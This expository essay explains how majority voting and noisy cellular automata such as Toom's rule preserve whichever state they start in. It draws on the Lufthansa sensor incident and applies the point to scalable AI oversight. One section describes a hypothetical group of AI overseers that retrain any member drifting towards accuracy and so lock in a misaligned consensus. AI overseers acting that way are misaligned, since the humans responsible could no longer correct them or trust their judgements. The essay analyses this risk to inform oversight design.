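# Stability without grounding: why self-correcting systems preserve whichever state they start in

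## Error correction and correctness are different properties

A system that repairs its own errors can be stable without being correct. It is stable if it removes deviations from the state that most of its parts share, and correct if that state matches an outside standard, such as the number an engineer meant to store or the angle at which an aircraft is actually flying. Majority voting, one of the simplest ways to build a reliable system from unreliable parts, provides stability, but whether the result is correct depends on what most of the parts held when the voting began. This is an old point in engineering that now matters for AI safety, because some proposals would have AI systems supervise other AI systems with little human checking.

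### Three copies of one bit

Heat, radiation or a weak circuit may occasionally flip a bit that a computer stores for a long time. To guard against this, engineers often store three copies of the bit. At regular intervals, a circuit reads the copies and overwrites all three with the value that at least two of them hold. This is called triple modular redundancy.

Suppose a bit should be 1 and the computer stores it as three copies, 111. If a disturbance flips the middle copy, leaving 101, the repair step sets every copy to the majority value and restores 111. Now suppose a fault while writing the bit stored 000. All three copies agree, so the repair step changes nothing. If a disturbance later flips the middle copy to the correct value, leaving 010, the next repair step changes it back to 0 because the other two copies are 0.

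The circuit works as designed in both cases. Its output depends on how many copies hold a 1, not on the value someone meant to store. Swapping 0 and 1 throughout the rule's description gives the same rule.

The memory protects a wrong value as strongly as a correct one. Let p be the chance that a given copy flips between one repair and the next, and assume that the copies flip independently. The memory changes its value only if two or three copies flip in the same interval, which has probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³, or 3p² − 2p³. For p = 1 per cent, this is about 3 in 10,000. A single copy would have a 1 in 100 chance of flipping, so triplication makes a change more than thirty times rarer, whether that change would corrupt a correct bit or fix a wrong one by luck.

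The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, analysed what happens when such votes are repeated many times and the voting devices themselves can fail. He began with a single memory unit that misfires in each cycle with a fixed probability ε. If ρ is the chance that the unit is "on" now, the chance one cycle later is (1 − ε)ρ + ε(1 − ρ), so the distance between ρ and one half is multiplied by 1 − 2ε each cycle. With ε at 1 per cent, a unit that starts "on" has only about a 57 per cent chance of being "on" after a hundred cycles. A unit that starts "off" drifts towards even odds at the same rate. The unit therefore loses right and wrong entries equally fast, and eventually its state carries no information about what was entered.

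Voting stops the forgetting. In von Neumann's remedy, three identical machines process the same input, and the result that most of them deliver "is assumed to be true". Let η be the chance that any one of three independent inputs to the voting device is wrong. The majority is then wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³, and once the device's own failures come in, the chance of a wrong output is

η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

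The output of one vote becomes an input to the next, so what matters is where η goes after many rounds. With ε at 1 per cent, a starting error of 40 per cent falls to 35, 29, 21, 12 and 5 per cent in successive rounds and settles near 1 per cent. A starting error of 60 per cent rises through 65, 71, 79, 88 and 95 per cent and settles near 99. At that level the lines agree with one another almost perfectly, and nearly all of them are wrong. (If the devices fail one time in six or more, the vote can hold neither value, and the error drifts to one half from any start, as it does in the lone unit.)

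Von Neumann saw both end points and ruled out the bad one in a parenthesis, by assuming that the process starts with an error below one half. This assumption is reasonable for circuits, because their designer knows what the inputs should be. But the final output is correct only because the designer makes the assumption true.

Ten years later, Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, applied the scheme to military and space computers that could not be repaired during operation. They considered permanent failures rather than the transient faults von Neumann had considered, but the same expression applies. If three modules each work with probability R, their majority vote is correct with probability 3R² − 2R³. Voting raises a reliability of 0.9 to 0.97 but lowers a reliability of 0.4 to 0.35. Lyons and Vanderkulk concluded that redundancy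 makes a reliable system more reliable but can make an unreliable one worse. Their calculation also assumes that the modules fail independently, which is hard to guarantee.

### Two frozen sensors

The assumption failed on a Lufthansa flight from Bilbao to Munich on 5 November 2014. The Airbus A321 had three sensors measuring the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing. The wing stalls if this angle grows too large, so the flight computers push the nose down when the measured angle passes a limit. The *Interim Report* (2015) by the BFU, Germany's federal bureau for aircraft accidents, describes how two of the sensors froze within about a minute of each other during the climb, one at 4.2 degrees and the other at 4.6. The limit falls as the aircraft gains speed, and by the time the co-pilot switched off the autopilot, it had dropped below the angle the computers were deriving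 from the frozen sensors. The computers pushed the nose down, and the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute while the co-pilot pulled back on the stick. About a minute into the descent, the computers rejected the only sensor that had not frozen.

The computers compared each reading with the mean of all three and rejected any that differed from it by too much. When two readings nearly coincide, the mean lies about twice as far from the third as from either of them, so the third always crosses the threshold first, much as it would lose a majority vote. The Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014* states that the third sensor was working and that the computer disregarded it because its program treated two similar values as the correct ones. The dive had already begun when the computers rejected the reading, so the rejection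 did not cause it. Even before then, the computers left the good reading out of their further calculations, because they used only the first two units as long as both passed the test.

The commander stopped the descent after the aircraft had lost about 4,000 feet, but he had to keep pulling on the stick to hold it level. The crew messaged the airline's technicians on the ground. The aircraft's fault display listed the third sensor, so the technicians first suggested looking up the three values and, if necessary, switching off the third unit. The crew tried this, but it changed nothing. At 08:52, nearly an hour after the first sensor froze, the technicians wrote that the first two sensors might be frozen and were perhaps reporting too high an angle. The crew switched off one of those two, which put the flight control system into a mode without the stall protection, and the commander no longer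 had to keep pulling on the stick to fly level. The aircraft landed safely in Munich.

The two frozen sensors passed the computers' test, so further comparison among the three sensors would not have exposed them. The technicians could also draw on their knowledge of how a real angle of attack behaves. A likely clue was that two readings had stayed constant through a climb, a dive and a long stretch of level flight, which would not look suspicious without that knowledge.

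### The vocabulary of larger systems

Three copies that all vote together are the smallest case of a much larger class of systems called cellular automata. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata* (2012) defines a cellular automaton as a set of simple units called cells, each in one of a finite number of states. At each time step, all cells change together according to an update rule, which computes a cell's next state from the states in its neighbourhood, a small set of nearby cells. According to the Santa Fe Institute's glossary entry *cellular automaton*, specifying a particular automaton requires the dimension of the lattice, the neighbourhood, the possible states and the update function.

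One possible update rule is majority vote, in which each cell takes the value that most cells in its neighbourhood hold. In Toom's rule, which the mathematician Andrei Toom devised in the 1970s, the neighbourhood is the cell itself and its neighbours to the north and east. No cell has access to the state of the whole grid, so any large-scale agreement results from many local votes.

Noise means that members of a system, such as memory cells, sensors or AI models, randomly fail to follow the update rule. A phase is a collective state that persists under noise and in which nearly all members hold the same value. A few members always differ because new failures keep occurring. If an outside standard says that the value should be 1, the phase of mostly 1s is right and the phase of mostly 0s is wrong. These labels come from the outside standard and are not part of the update rule.

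Grounding is any influence on the system that depends on which value is right. An anchor is a member or outside source that supplies grounding and does not change with the vote. On the flight to Munich, the technicians ended up as an anchor because their advice depended on which sensors had failed, and the two agreeing sensors could not outvote them. In a memory, an anchor might be a fourth copy that the computer rereads from the original document each time.

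A steady push towards one value, or bias, is not enough for grounding. If radiation turned 0s into 1s more often than the reverse, it would help a memory that ought to hold 1s, but it would push in the same direction if the memory ought to hold 0s. A bias can move a system from one phase to the other, but it reliably does so in the right direction only if something ties the bias to the outside standard.

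### AI systems that oversee AI systems

AI oversight of AI means that one AI system judges, corrects or helps to train another. A model may grade another model's answers, and the grades may then steer that model's training. It may also critique a draft, or monitor an agent (a model that carries out tasks through software tools) and block a step that looks dangerous. Much of this work is called scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites two definitions of the term. Amodei and colleagues (2016) meant the problem of aligning the training of AI models with limited human oversight, and Bowman and colleagues (2022) meant the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) observes that human supervision scales badly when agents work too quickly for people to check,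 or in fields that their human checkers do not know well. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) makes the stronger claim that people can no longer supervise reliably once AI systems surpass human abilities. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) stated that their approach would not rely purely on human overseers for sufficiently powerful systems. They added that if AI comes to automate AI research, people may have very little calendar time to notice problems and react, and AI may have to take on more of the safety work itself.

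The main proposals each keep a place for human judgement. In debate, two AI systems argue for and against a claim, and a person decides between the arguments. In recursive reward modelling, a hierarchy of learned evaluators supervises the system, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* describes the top of the hierarchy as "ultimately grounded in human judgement". Constitutional AI has models give feedback based on principles that people wrote beforehand; *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes these principles as a partial substitute for continuous human judgement. The person who judges the debate and the written principles could both serve as anchors in the sense used above. How well they do so depends on how many steps separate them from the system being supervised, and on whether anyone can tell when an intermediate evaluator has gone wrong.

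Such protocols have been proposed, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* finds no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production. It also reports no known literature on the obvious alternative, scaling up human oversight to handle the volume of code and experiments that automated AI research would produce.

Suppose a company runs ten overseers that review each other's judgements and help retrain any overseer that deviates. If one begins to approve work that the other nine reject, the nine correct it. From inside the group this looks like quality control, and it is if the nine are right. But suppose all ten came out of training with a slight preference for reports that sound confident over reports that are accurate. If one overseer drifted towards accuracy, the others would train it back. The group would have a misaligned consensus, meaning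 that the overseers agree on a standard that differs from what the responsible humans intend. If the argument for lock-in is right, such a group would preserve its starting state, like the memory that started at 000.

The comparison between memory cells and AI overseers may not hold. A memory cell has access only to the other cells, whereas an AI overseer has learned from a lot of human writing, can check some claims against the world and may change its verdict when given a good argument. Any of these could be a source of grounding inside the group. But models with similar training are likely to share some of their mistakes, much as two sensors froze in the same cold air. The standard for correctness is also less definite than in a memory, because the people responsible may not have decided what they want in every case an overseer has to judge.

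Overseers that correct one another might converge on what people intend, or they might keep whatever consensus they began with. Which one happens depends on whether what is actually right influences their corrections at all and, if it does, whether that influence is strong enough to overturn an agreement that the group keeps repairing.

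## How Toom's rule removes errors under noise

In a triplicated bit, every copy takes part in every vote. A large memory built that way would need a wire from each cell to all the others, so it matters whether voting only with nearest neighbours can work as well. Suppose the cells of an enormous grid all start at 0 or all start at 1, and each cell occasionally fails to follow its rule. The grid works as a one-bit memory if someone who inspects it much later can still tell which state it started in.

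No finite grid can do this for ever. If any cell can fail at any step, there is a minute chance that all of them fail at once and 0s turn into 1s everywhere. Given unlimited time, this and the reverse will both happen, until the state of the grid no longer depends on how it began. Mathematicians call such a system ergodic. On an infinite grid no single accident can flip every cell, so the question is whether the chance that a given cell differs from its starting value stays below some fixed level, say one third, however long the grid runs. According to Gács (2023), in *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom*, a group of mathematicians around Ilya Piatetski-Shapiro in Moscow took up such questions in the early 1960s. For some years researchers considered the conjecture that every noisy cellular automaton is ergodic, even on an infinite grid, until Toom proved it false.

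### Votes that leave islands standing

The simplest candidate is a row of cells in which each cell takes the majority value among itself and its left and right neighbours. Noise will sooner or later produce an island, a finite group of cells that differ from their surroundings, such as a run of ten 1s in a row of 0s. This rule leaves the island unchanged. The last 1 in the run stays at 1 because it and one of its neighbours are both 1s, and the 0 just outside the run stays at 0 for the same reason.

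Only noise moves the ends of the island. If noise turns the outermost 1 to 0, it matches the 0 beside it, so the next vote keeps it at 0 and the island loses a cell. If noise turns the neighbouring 0 to 1, the island gains a cell. Both ends therefore move at random, and the island's length follows a random walk. The walk is certain to reach zero eventually, but the expected time is infinite, and noise creates many more islands in the meantime. Lawrence Gray proved in 1987 that such a row is ergodic. His proof covers every two-valued monotonic rule in which cells respond only to their nearest neighbours. A rule is monotonic if changing inputs from 0 to 1 never changes its output from 1 to 0, which is true of all majority votes.

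In the five-cell vote on a two-dimensional grid, each cell takes the majority value among itself and its neighbours to the north, south, east and west. This vote leaves a square island of 1s unchanged, even at its corners. A corner cell and its two neighbours inside the island make three votes out of five for 1, so the corner stays at 1. A 0 that touches the side of the square has only one 1 among its five votes, so it stays at 0. Swart, Szabó and Toninelli point out in *Peierls bounds from Toom contours* (2022) that without noise even a two-by-two block lasts for ever.

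Noise helps a little in removing larger squares. If a corner cell of the square fails and turns to 0, three of its five votes are now 0s, so the change sticks and exposes two new corners. Gács reports that simulations and informal arguments suggest a square of side n clears in about n² steps if failures favour neither value. It is still unknown whether the five-cell vote is ergodic under small, unbiased noise.

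### A lopsided vote

Toom's rule drops the southern and western voters and keeps the other three. Swart and colleagues trace the rule to Vasilyev, Petrovskaya and Piatetski-Shapiro, who simulated it on a computer in 1969. Toom heard of their work in a seminar, and in 1974 he published a method that is enough to prove that the rule withstands noise.

Take an island of 1s in the shape of a right triangle, with the right angle at the southwest and a side of 3, counted in steps from one corner cell to the next. North is up. Without noise, the grid develops as follows:

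```
step 0     step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4
1 0 0 0    0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0
1 1 0 0    1 0 0 0    0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0
1 1 1 0    1 1 0 0    1 0 0 0    0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0
1 1 1 1    1 1 1 0    1 1 0 0    1 0 0 0    0 0 0 0
```

The cells on the sloping side have 0s to the north and east, so they turn to 0. Every other cell in the triangle has 1s in both places and stays 1. A 0 just outside the left side has a 1 to its east but a 0 to its north, and a 0 just below the bottom has a 1 to its north but a 0 to its east, so neither changes. The triangle has therefore shrunk from side 3 to side 2. In general, a triangle of side c shrinks to side c − 1 in one step and vanishes after c + 1 steps.

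*Phase transitions in probabilistic cellular automata* (Ponselet, 2013) extends the argument to islands of any shape by drawing such a triangle around them. Because the rule is monotonic, filling the triangle with extra 1s cannot shorten the island's life. The full triangle vanishes after c + 1 steps, so the island must be gone by then. The island may grow at first, since two 1s to the north and east of a 0 turn it into a 1 before they disappear, but it always stays within the shrinking triangle. The two-by-two block that the five-cell vote preserves vanishes in three steps. A square with 100 cells on each side vanishes in 199 steps, whereas the five-cell vote under unbiased noise would take on the order of 10,000.

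Toom's rule removes islands even though cells have no information about whether they are inside or outside one. Any boundary that slopes from northwest to southeast moves one cell southwest at each step, whichever value lies on which side. On an island's northeastern flank, this movement shrinks the island. On the southwestern flank, it extends the island, but only until the island has filled the corner between its westernmost column and its southernmost row, because straight vertical and horizontal boundaries do not move. The five-cell vote has no such drift because it treats opposite flanks alike. Swapping 0 and 1 leaves a majority vote unchanged, so Toom's rule also removes islands of 0s surrounded by 1s.

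### Which rules erode islands

A rule is called an eroder if it removes every finite island when there is no noise. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary rule is an eroder, even in one dimension. But for monotonic rules with two values, Toom found a simple geometric test that works in any number of dimensions.

The test uses null sets, which are sets of cells in the neighbourhood that force the output to 0 when they all hold 0, whatever the other cells hold. The convex hull of a set of cells is the smallest convex shape that contains them. For two cells it is a line segment, and for three cells not in a line it is a triangle. A rule removes all islands of 1s exactly when no single point lies in the convex hulls of all its null sets.

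For Toom's rule, let (0,0) be the cell itself, (1,0) its eastern neighbour and (0,1) its northern neighbour. Any two of the three decide the vote, so the smallest null sets are the pairs

- (0,0) and (0,1),
- (0,0) and (1,0),
- (1,0) and (0,1).

(Gács's survey has (1,1) instead of (0,1) in the last pair, but the cell at (1,1) is not in the neighbourhood. Ponselet gives the correct pair.) The hulls are the three sides of a small triangle. Any two sides meet at a corner, but no point lies on all three, so the rule is an eroder. Each pair also explains how one side of the shrinking triangle in the example behaves. Along the left side, a 0 just outside the island has another 0 to its north, and this majority keeps the cell at 0. Along the bottom, a 0 just outside the island stays 0 because its eastern neighbour is also 0. On the sloping side, a 1 has 0s to its north and east, so it becomes a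 0.

In the five-cell vote, any three cells form a null set. The hulls of these ten sets are two line segments and eight triangles, and Ponselet shows that all of them contain the centre cell, so the rule fails the test. The vote among three cells in a row also fails, because the hulls of all three pairs contain the middle cell. A rule can fail even if the common point is not a cell. If its smallest null sets are the two pairs of opposite corners of a unit square, their hulls cross at the middle of the square, so the rule is not an eroder.

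The test also explains why, in one dimension, a monotonic rule with two values can remove islands of one value but not of both. In one dimension, every hull is an interval. If the hulls of the null sets have no common point, two of them must be disjoint, with a gap between them. Any set of cells that can force the output to 1 must share a cell with every null set, since otherwise the rule would have to output both 0 and 1. Such a set therefore has cells on both sides of the gap, and its hull covers the gap. All the hulls for 1 then have the gap in common, so the rule cannot remove islands of 0s.

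### Why rare failures do not add up

Erosion describes what happens without noise. Under noise, new islands appear while older ones are still shrinking. Toom's stability theorem, in its general form of 1980, shows that errors still stay rare if failures are rare enough. It applies to any monotonic two-valued rule that removes islands of 1s, called an eroder. If every cell starts at 0 and the failure rate is at most ε, the chance that a given cell holds a 1 stays below a bound that depends on ε but not on time, and this bound goes to zero with ε. Conversely, a rule that is not an eroder does not have this stability. Toom's rule removes islands of both values, so both uniform starting states are stable, and the infinite grid stays in whichever of its two phases it started in.

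The theorem requires that, for every finite set S of points, the probability of failures at all of them is at most ε^|S|. A point is a particular cell at a particular step, and |S| is the number of points in S. Independent failures meet this condition if each has a probability of at most ε. The failure rate may also vary from place to place or depend on nearby values, as long as it never exceeds ε. The condition does not limit how strongly failures may favour one value.

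The theorem's noise condition excludes frequent failures with a common cause. Suppose a power surge makes all the cells in a block of a hundred fail together once in a million steps. Then ε¹⁰⁰ must be at least one in a million, so ε must be at least 0.87, which is too high for the theorem to give a useful guarantee. A small ε also doesn't describe the failure of the two sensors that froze within a minute of each other on the flight to Munich.

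The proof is a counting argument, which Gács (2021) simplifies in *A new version of Toom's proof*. Suppose all cells start at 0 and some cell later holds a 1. Either that cell has just failed, or at least two of the three cells in its vote held 1s one step earlier. Those 1s can be traced back in the same way, and because the grid began with only 0s, every chain of causes ends at a failure. From these chains Gács extracts a tree that connects the cell to failures responsible for its value.

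A large tree must contain many failures because a triangle of 1s loses one unit of side at each step. The group of 1s behind a lasting error is therefore wider the further back one traces it. An error that lasted a hundred steps without new failures would have to start as an island about a hundred cells wide, and the number of failures needed to create an island grows in proportion to its width. Gács proves that a tree with n failures has at most 4(n − 1) connections.

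It remains to compare the number of possible trees with the improbability of each. Let r be the largest number of connections that any point can have. Then there are at most 2r(16r⁸)ⁿ⁻¹ trees with n failures, and by the noise condition the n failures in any particular tree all occur with probability at most εⁿ. Adding up over all n, the chance that the cell holds a 1 is at most

2rε × [1 + 16r⁸ε + (16r⁸ε)² + …].

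Each additional failure multiplies the number of trees by 16r⁸ and the probability of each tree by ε. If 16r⁸ε is less than one half, the bracket is less than 2, and the chance of a 1 is below 4rε at all times. For Toom's rule on a plane, r is 12, so the argument works for ε below 1/(32 × 12⁸), or about 7 in 100 billion. The chance that a cell deviates is then less than 48ε.

### How much noise, and for how long

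The noise level that Toom's rule has been proved to tolerate is far below the level it tolerates in simulations. Swart and colleagues proved that the noise threshold is at least 3⁻²¹, about 1 in 10 billion. In the same year, Hartarsky and Szabó (2022) raised this bound to 2.8 in a million in *Subcritical bootstrap percolation via Toom contours*. Both bounds assume that noise only pushes cells away from their starting value, which is the hardest case because under a monotonic rule a failure in the other direction can only help. Simulations with this kind of noise give a threshold of about 5.3 per cent, nearly twenty thousand times the proven figure, and Gács cites simulations that suggest about 6 per cent. Hartarsky and Szabó also sketch a proof that the threshold is below 24.52 per cent.

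*Squeezing codes* (Lake and Ro, 2025) gives a much higher threshold for Toom's rule, around 14 per cent. Most of the difference comes from how Lake and Ro define noise. In their model, noise sets a cell to a random value, with equal chances of 0 and 1 if the noise is unbiased. Half of the affected cells therefore get the value that the rule would have given them anyway, so a noise level of 14 per cent means that about 7 per cent of updates go wrong, which is close to the other estimates. Two differences remain. Failures in both directions do less damage than failures in one, and Lake and Ro quote the figure while discussing cells that update at random times instead of all together. On any of these estimates, a grid of neighbours tolerates less than half the failure rate at which von Neumann's repeated vote breaks down, which is one in six.

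A real memory is finite and will eventually lose its stored state, so the practical question is how long it lasts. Theorists usually study a square grid whose opposite edges join, so that a cell on the northern edge has its northern neighbour on the southern edge. Unlike an island, a strip of deviating cells that runs all the way round this grid along a row or column stays in place under Toom's rule. To start such a strip, noise must produce a number of failures proportional to the grid's side length L, and the chance that so many coincide falls exponentially as L grows. When the noise is weak enough, the expected lifetime therefore grows at least exponentially with L.

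Gács gives an explicit bound for a three-dimensional relative of the rule. For a finite system, the bound is 4rε plus a term that grows in proportion to the elapsed time and contains the factor (2r²ε^(1/12))^m, where m is the side of the grid. This factor shrinks as m grows only if 2r²ε^(1/12) is less than 1. Here r = 24, so ε must be below about 2 × 10⁻³⁷. No real component is that reliable, so the evidence for long lifetimes at practical failure rates comes from simulation.

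This protection depends on the grid's joined edges, because a single cell that no neighbour can correct can undo it for all the others. If the grid has ordinary edges, the cell in its northeastern corner has no neighbours to the north or east, so it keeps its value until noise changes it. Lake and Ro consider a grid of 0s under weak noise that only produces 1s. Once noise turns the corner cell to 1, that cell can never return to 0. Its western and southern neighbours then can't return to 0 after they turn to 1, and the 1s spread across the grid. The lifetime therefore grows only in proportion to L.

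### From one bit to a whole computation

Gács and John Reif showed in 1988 that keeping one bit safe is enough for reliable computing. They started with a one-dimensional cellular automaton that can carry out any computation if its cells never fail, and replaced each cell with a plane of cells that should all hold the same symbol. At each step, every cell first takes the Toom vote within its own plane, which removes islands of deviating symbols. The cells then apply the original automaton's rule along the lines that run through the planes, so that many copies of the computation proceed side by side. The resulting three-dimensional machine is made of unreliable cells and has wires only between nearby cells, whereas von Neumann's circuits relied on randomly permuted wires that could run any distance.

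For a computation of limited length, the planes can be small. Piotr Berman and Janos Simon improved Gács and Reif's estimates to show that if the original automaton has S cells and runs for T steps, planes with sides proportional to log(ST) are enough. For a million cells and a billion steps, the square of log₂(ST) is about 2,500, so that many copies of each symbol are enough, up to a constant factor.

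It took longer to settle whether a single row of cells could also remain stable under noise. No monotonic rule with two values can work in one dimension, and many researchers believed that every noisy one-dimensional automaton was ergodic. In 1978, Gács, Kurdyumov and Levin proposed a simple non-monotonic rule that erases islands of both values, but it turned out to fail at least under strongly one-sided noise. Kurdyumov then outlined a more elaborate design, and Gács worked out the details in papers published in 1986 and 2001. In his automaton, groups of cells simulate the cells of a similar but more reliable automaton, groups of those simulated cells simulate a third, and so on without end. Each level corrects larger clusters of failures than the one below. This disproved the conjecture, but the automaton's cells need a very large number of states. Lake and Ro call even simulating it on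 a computer a prohibitively daunting task, and Gács describes the search for a simpler example as unfinished.

### Other robust memories, and memory without a clock

For decades, Toom's rule and its close relatives were almost the only simple memories known to survive every kind of weak noise. More recently, Lake and others found that majority votes over other sufficiently asymmetric neighbourhoods can do the same. They also showed that a majority vote cannot survive every kind of weak noise if a half-turn maps its neighbourhood onto itself, as it does for the five-cell vote.

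The squeezing codes of Lake and Ro remove islands by a different mechanism. The version they call R alternates between two kinds of step. At even steps, a cell becomes 1 only if it and its northern and southern neighbours all hold 1, so 0s spread vertically. At odd steps, it becomes 1 if it or its eastern or western neighbour holds 1, so 1s spread horizontally. An island of 0s four cells wide and four tall becomes two wide and six tall after one round of both steps, and disappears after the next. An island of 1s becomes wider and flatter until it disappears. An island can therefore grow before it vanishes, but Lake and Ro use Toom's theorem to prove that both phases are stable under weak noise.

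That proof, like everything so far about Toom's rule, assumes that all cells update at the same instant. A chip can supply a common clock, but the clock must never fail. A looser group, such as AI overseers that revise their judgements whenever a new case reaches them, would have no common clock. The usual model of such a group lets each cell update at independent random times, and Gray proved in 1999 that Toom's rule keeps both phases under this schedule. Some squeezing codes do better than others without a clock. In simulations by Lake and Ro, the threshold of the R code fell from about 15 per cent noise with a clock to about 3 per cent without one. The R code was still a good memory, since the measured lifetimes imply that with noise at a tenth of the threshold, every three cells added to the side of the grid make the memory last roughly ten times as long.

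Another of their codes, T, depends on cells updating simultaneously. If each cell has less than about a 38 per cent chance of updating at any given step, a small island no longer shrinks, even without noise, but turns into a patch of disorder that spreads across the whole grid. A rule can therefore be an eroder under simultaneous updates but unstable without them.

Simulations can suggest that the R code survives without a clock but cannot prove it. *Renormalization for Robust Memory without Synchronization* (Chakraborty and Lee, 2026) proves it. The proof is difficult because the same surroundings can lead to opposite results. If a cell has a 1 to its east and a 0 to its north, a horizontal update sets it to 1 and a vertical update sets it to 0, and the order of the two updates is random. Gray's method does not directly cover this case.

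Chakraborty and Lee divide space and time into large blocks and treat each block as one cell of a coarser automaton whose cells all update at once. They show that over the duration of a block, the random updates clear away deviating cells at least as well as a deterministic eroder would, apart from occasional errors. These errors become rarer as the blocks get larger, until they are sparse enough for Toom's theorem to apply to the coarse automaton. The proof allows horizontal and vertical updates to occur at somewhat different rates. The R code loses its stability in three dimensions, but the same method yields a new family of rules, which Chakraborty and Lee call cross-gated, that preserve both phases in two and three dimensions.

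## Why the rule protects the wrong phase as well as the right one

Under Toom's rule, a large grid stays in whichever phase it started in, right or wrong. If failures favour neither value, the two phases are equally protected by symmetry. Both phases also survive failures that favour one of them. An outside source that keeps pushing cells towards the right value acts on the grid like biased noise, so a wrong phase can survive steady correction too.

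### Swapping 0s and 1s

Changing every 0 on a grid to a 1 and every 1 to a 0 reverses the outcome of every majority vote. The swap therefore commutes with Toom's rule, meaning that swapping the values before applying the rule gives the same result as swapping them afterwards.

To include noise, suppose that after each vote a cell that should be 0 turns into a 1 with probability p, and a cell that should be 1 turns into a 0 with probability q. Let p equal q, and compare a grid that starts with only 0s with one that starts with only 1s. If failures hit the same cells at the same steps in both grids, each grid remains the exact negative of the other. Any pattern of failures is equally likely in both, so for every cell and every step t,

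P(the cell is 1 at step t, starting from all 0s) = P(the cell is 0 at step t, starting from all 1s).

Every guarantee for one phase therefore holds for the other, including the 48ε bound on the chance that a cell deviates, the time it takes to remove an island, and the lifetime of a finite grid. Calling one phase wrong changes neither the rule nor the failure rates. Someone who measured only how rare deviations are and how fast they disappear could not tell whether the memory was right.

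For some rules, swapping 0s and 1s leaves the rule unchanged only if the grid is also rotated or reflected. Chakraborty and Lee allow for this in their version of the argument. In the R code, 0s spread vertically and 1s spread horizontally. Swapping the values reverses these directions, but a quarter turn of the grid restores them, so the two phases are also equally stable.

### Noise that favours one value

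Suppose that p is larger than q, so failures produce 1s more readily than 0s and the phase of 0s is at a disadvantage. Because the rule is monotonic, failures from 1 to 0 can only help that phase, so Toom's theorem guarantees that it is stable whenever p is below some threshold, whatever the value of q. Swapping 0s and 1s shows that the phase of 1s is stable whenever q is below the same threshold. If both rates are below it, both phases are stable, even if p is a thousand times q. Ponselet notes that at low noise the two phases of Toom's rule coexist at any bias.

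Physicists describe the noise by its total strength and its bias:

T = p + q and H = (p − q)/(p + q).

If 3 per cent of the cells that should be 0 turn into 1s at each step and 1 per cent of the cells that should be 1 turn into 0s, then T is 4 per cent and H is 0.5. Unbiased noise has H = 0, and noise that produces only 1s has H = 1. The letters come from an analogy with magnets, where T is temperature and H is an external magnetic field. The coexistence region is the set of pairs (T, H) at which both phases are stable. Muñoz, de los Santos and Telo da Gama explain in *Generic two-phase coexistence in nonequilibrium systems* that this region is widest at low noise, where a phase can be truly stable even under a fairly large bias against it.

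Ray, Laflamme and Kubica (2023) measured where the coexistence region ends in *Protecting information via probabilistic cellular automata*. They started simulated grids of various sizes in one phase and recorded how long it took for most cells to hold the other value. Inside the region, this lifetime grows exponentially with the grid's side length, and the boundary is where that growth stops. The table gives their results for Toom's rule with a common clock. The last two columns, derived from the definitions of T and H, show the failure rates at the boundary relative to the phase that the noise works against.

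| Bias H | Highest tolerated noise T | Harmful failures | Helpful failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.7% | 8.9% | 8.9% |
| 0.125 | 12.5% | 7.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.25 | 10.6% | 6.6% | 4.0% |
| 0.5 | 8.0% | 6.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.75 | 6.6% | 5.8% | 0.8% |
| 1 | 5.6% | 5.6% | 0% |

If the total noise is below about 5.6 per cent, no bias can destabilise either phase. Helpful failures raise the tolerated rate of harmful ones only from 5.6 to 8.9 per cent. The last row agrees well with the previous section's estimates of 5.3 and 6 per cent for one-sided noise.

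### Why a magnet gives way

In most systems with two stable phases, a bias leaves only one of them stable. The standard example is the Ising model, a model of magnets. Its cells also hold one of two values on a grid, but each cell tends to align with all four of its neighbours, and heat supplies the noise. Below a critical temperature and without a magnetic field, the model can remain in either phase. Any field, however weak, leaves only the phase it favours stable. The blog post *Resolution of Toom’s rule paradox* calls the other phase metastable, meaning that it lasts only until a large enough island of the favoured value forms and spreads.

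Under the Gibbs phase rule, two phases of a system in thermal equilibrium can coexist only if their free energies are exactly equal, which takes fine tuning. In a diagram of temperature against field, the Ising model's phases therefore coexist along a line, whereas those of Toom's rule coexist over an area.

The physicists Charles Bennett and Geoffrey Grinstein explained the difference in 1985 by looking at how the boundaries of islands move. In the Ising model without a field, a straight boundary stays where it is on average. A curved one moves only because of surface tension, which is weaker the gentler the curve. An island of radius r therefore shrinks at a speed of a/r, where a is a constant, and takes a time of r²/2a to disappear. A field that favours the island pushes its boundary outwards at a speed proportional to the field's strength h, say bh. The radius then changes at the rate

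dr/dt = bh − a/r.

An island smaller than a/(bh) shrinks, but a larger one grows until it fills the grid. Weakening the field raises this critical size, but noise will still eventually create an island that exceeds it.

The wait can be extremely long, because the critical island's perimeter is proportional to 1/h and the chance that noise creates such an island falls exponentially with the perimeter. This fits the formula that Chakraborty and Lee cite for the two-dimensional Ising model, in which the disfavoured phase lasts about e^(C/h), where C depends on the temperature. Halving the field h therefore roughly squares the lifetime. Once the grid is large, enlarging it further does not prolong the lifetime, whereas under Toom's rule it would.

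Under Toom's rule, the speed at which an island shrinks hardly depends on its size. The triangle of 1s from the previous section has a sloping side that moves inwards by one cell per step. If failures favour 1s, some of the 0s just outside the left and bottom sides turn into 1s and stay that way, so these sides move outwards. If each moves at u cells per step, their length shrinks by 1 − 2u cells per step, whether they are 10 cells long or 10,000. This is rough, since noise also slows the sloping side, but it shows why there is no critical size. If the bias is weak enough for small islands of the favoured value to shrink, large ones shrink too.

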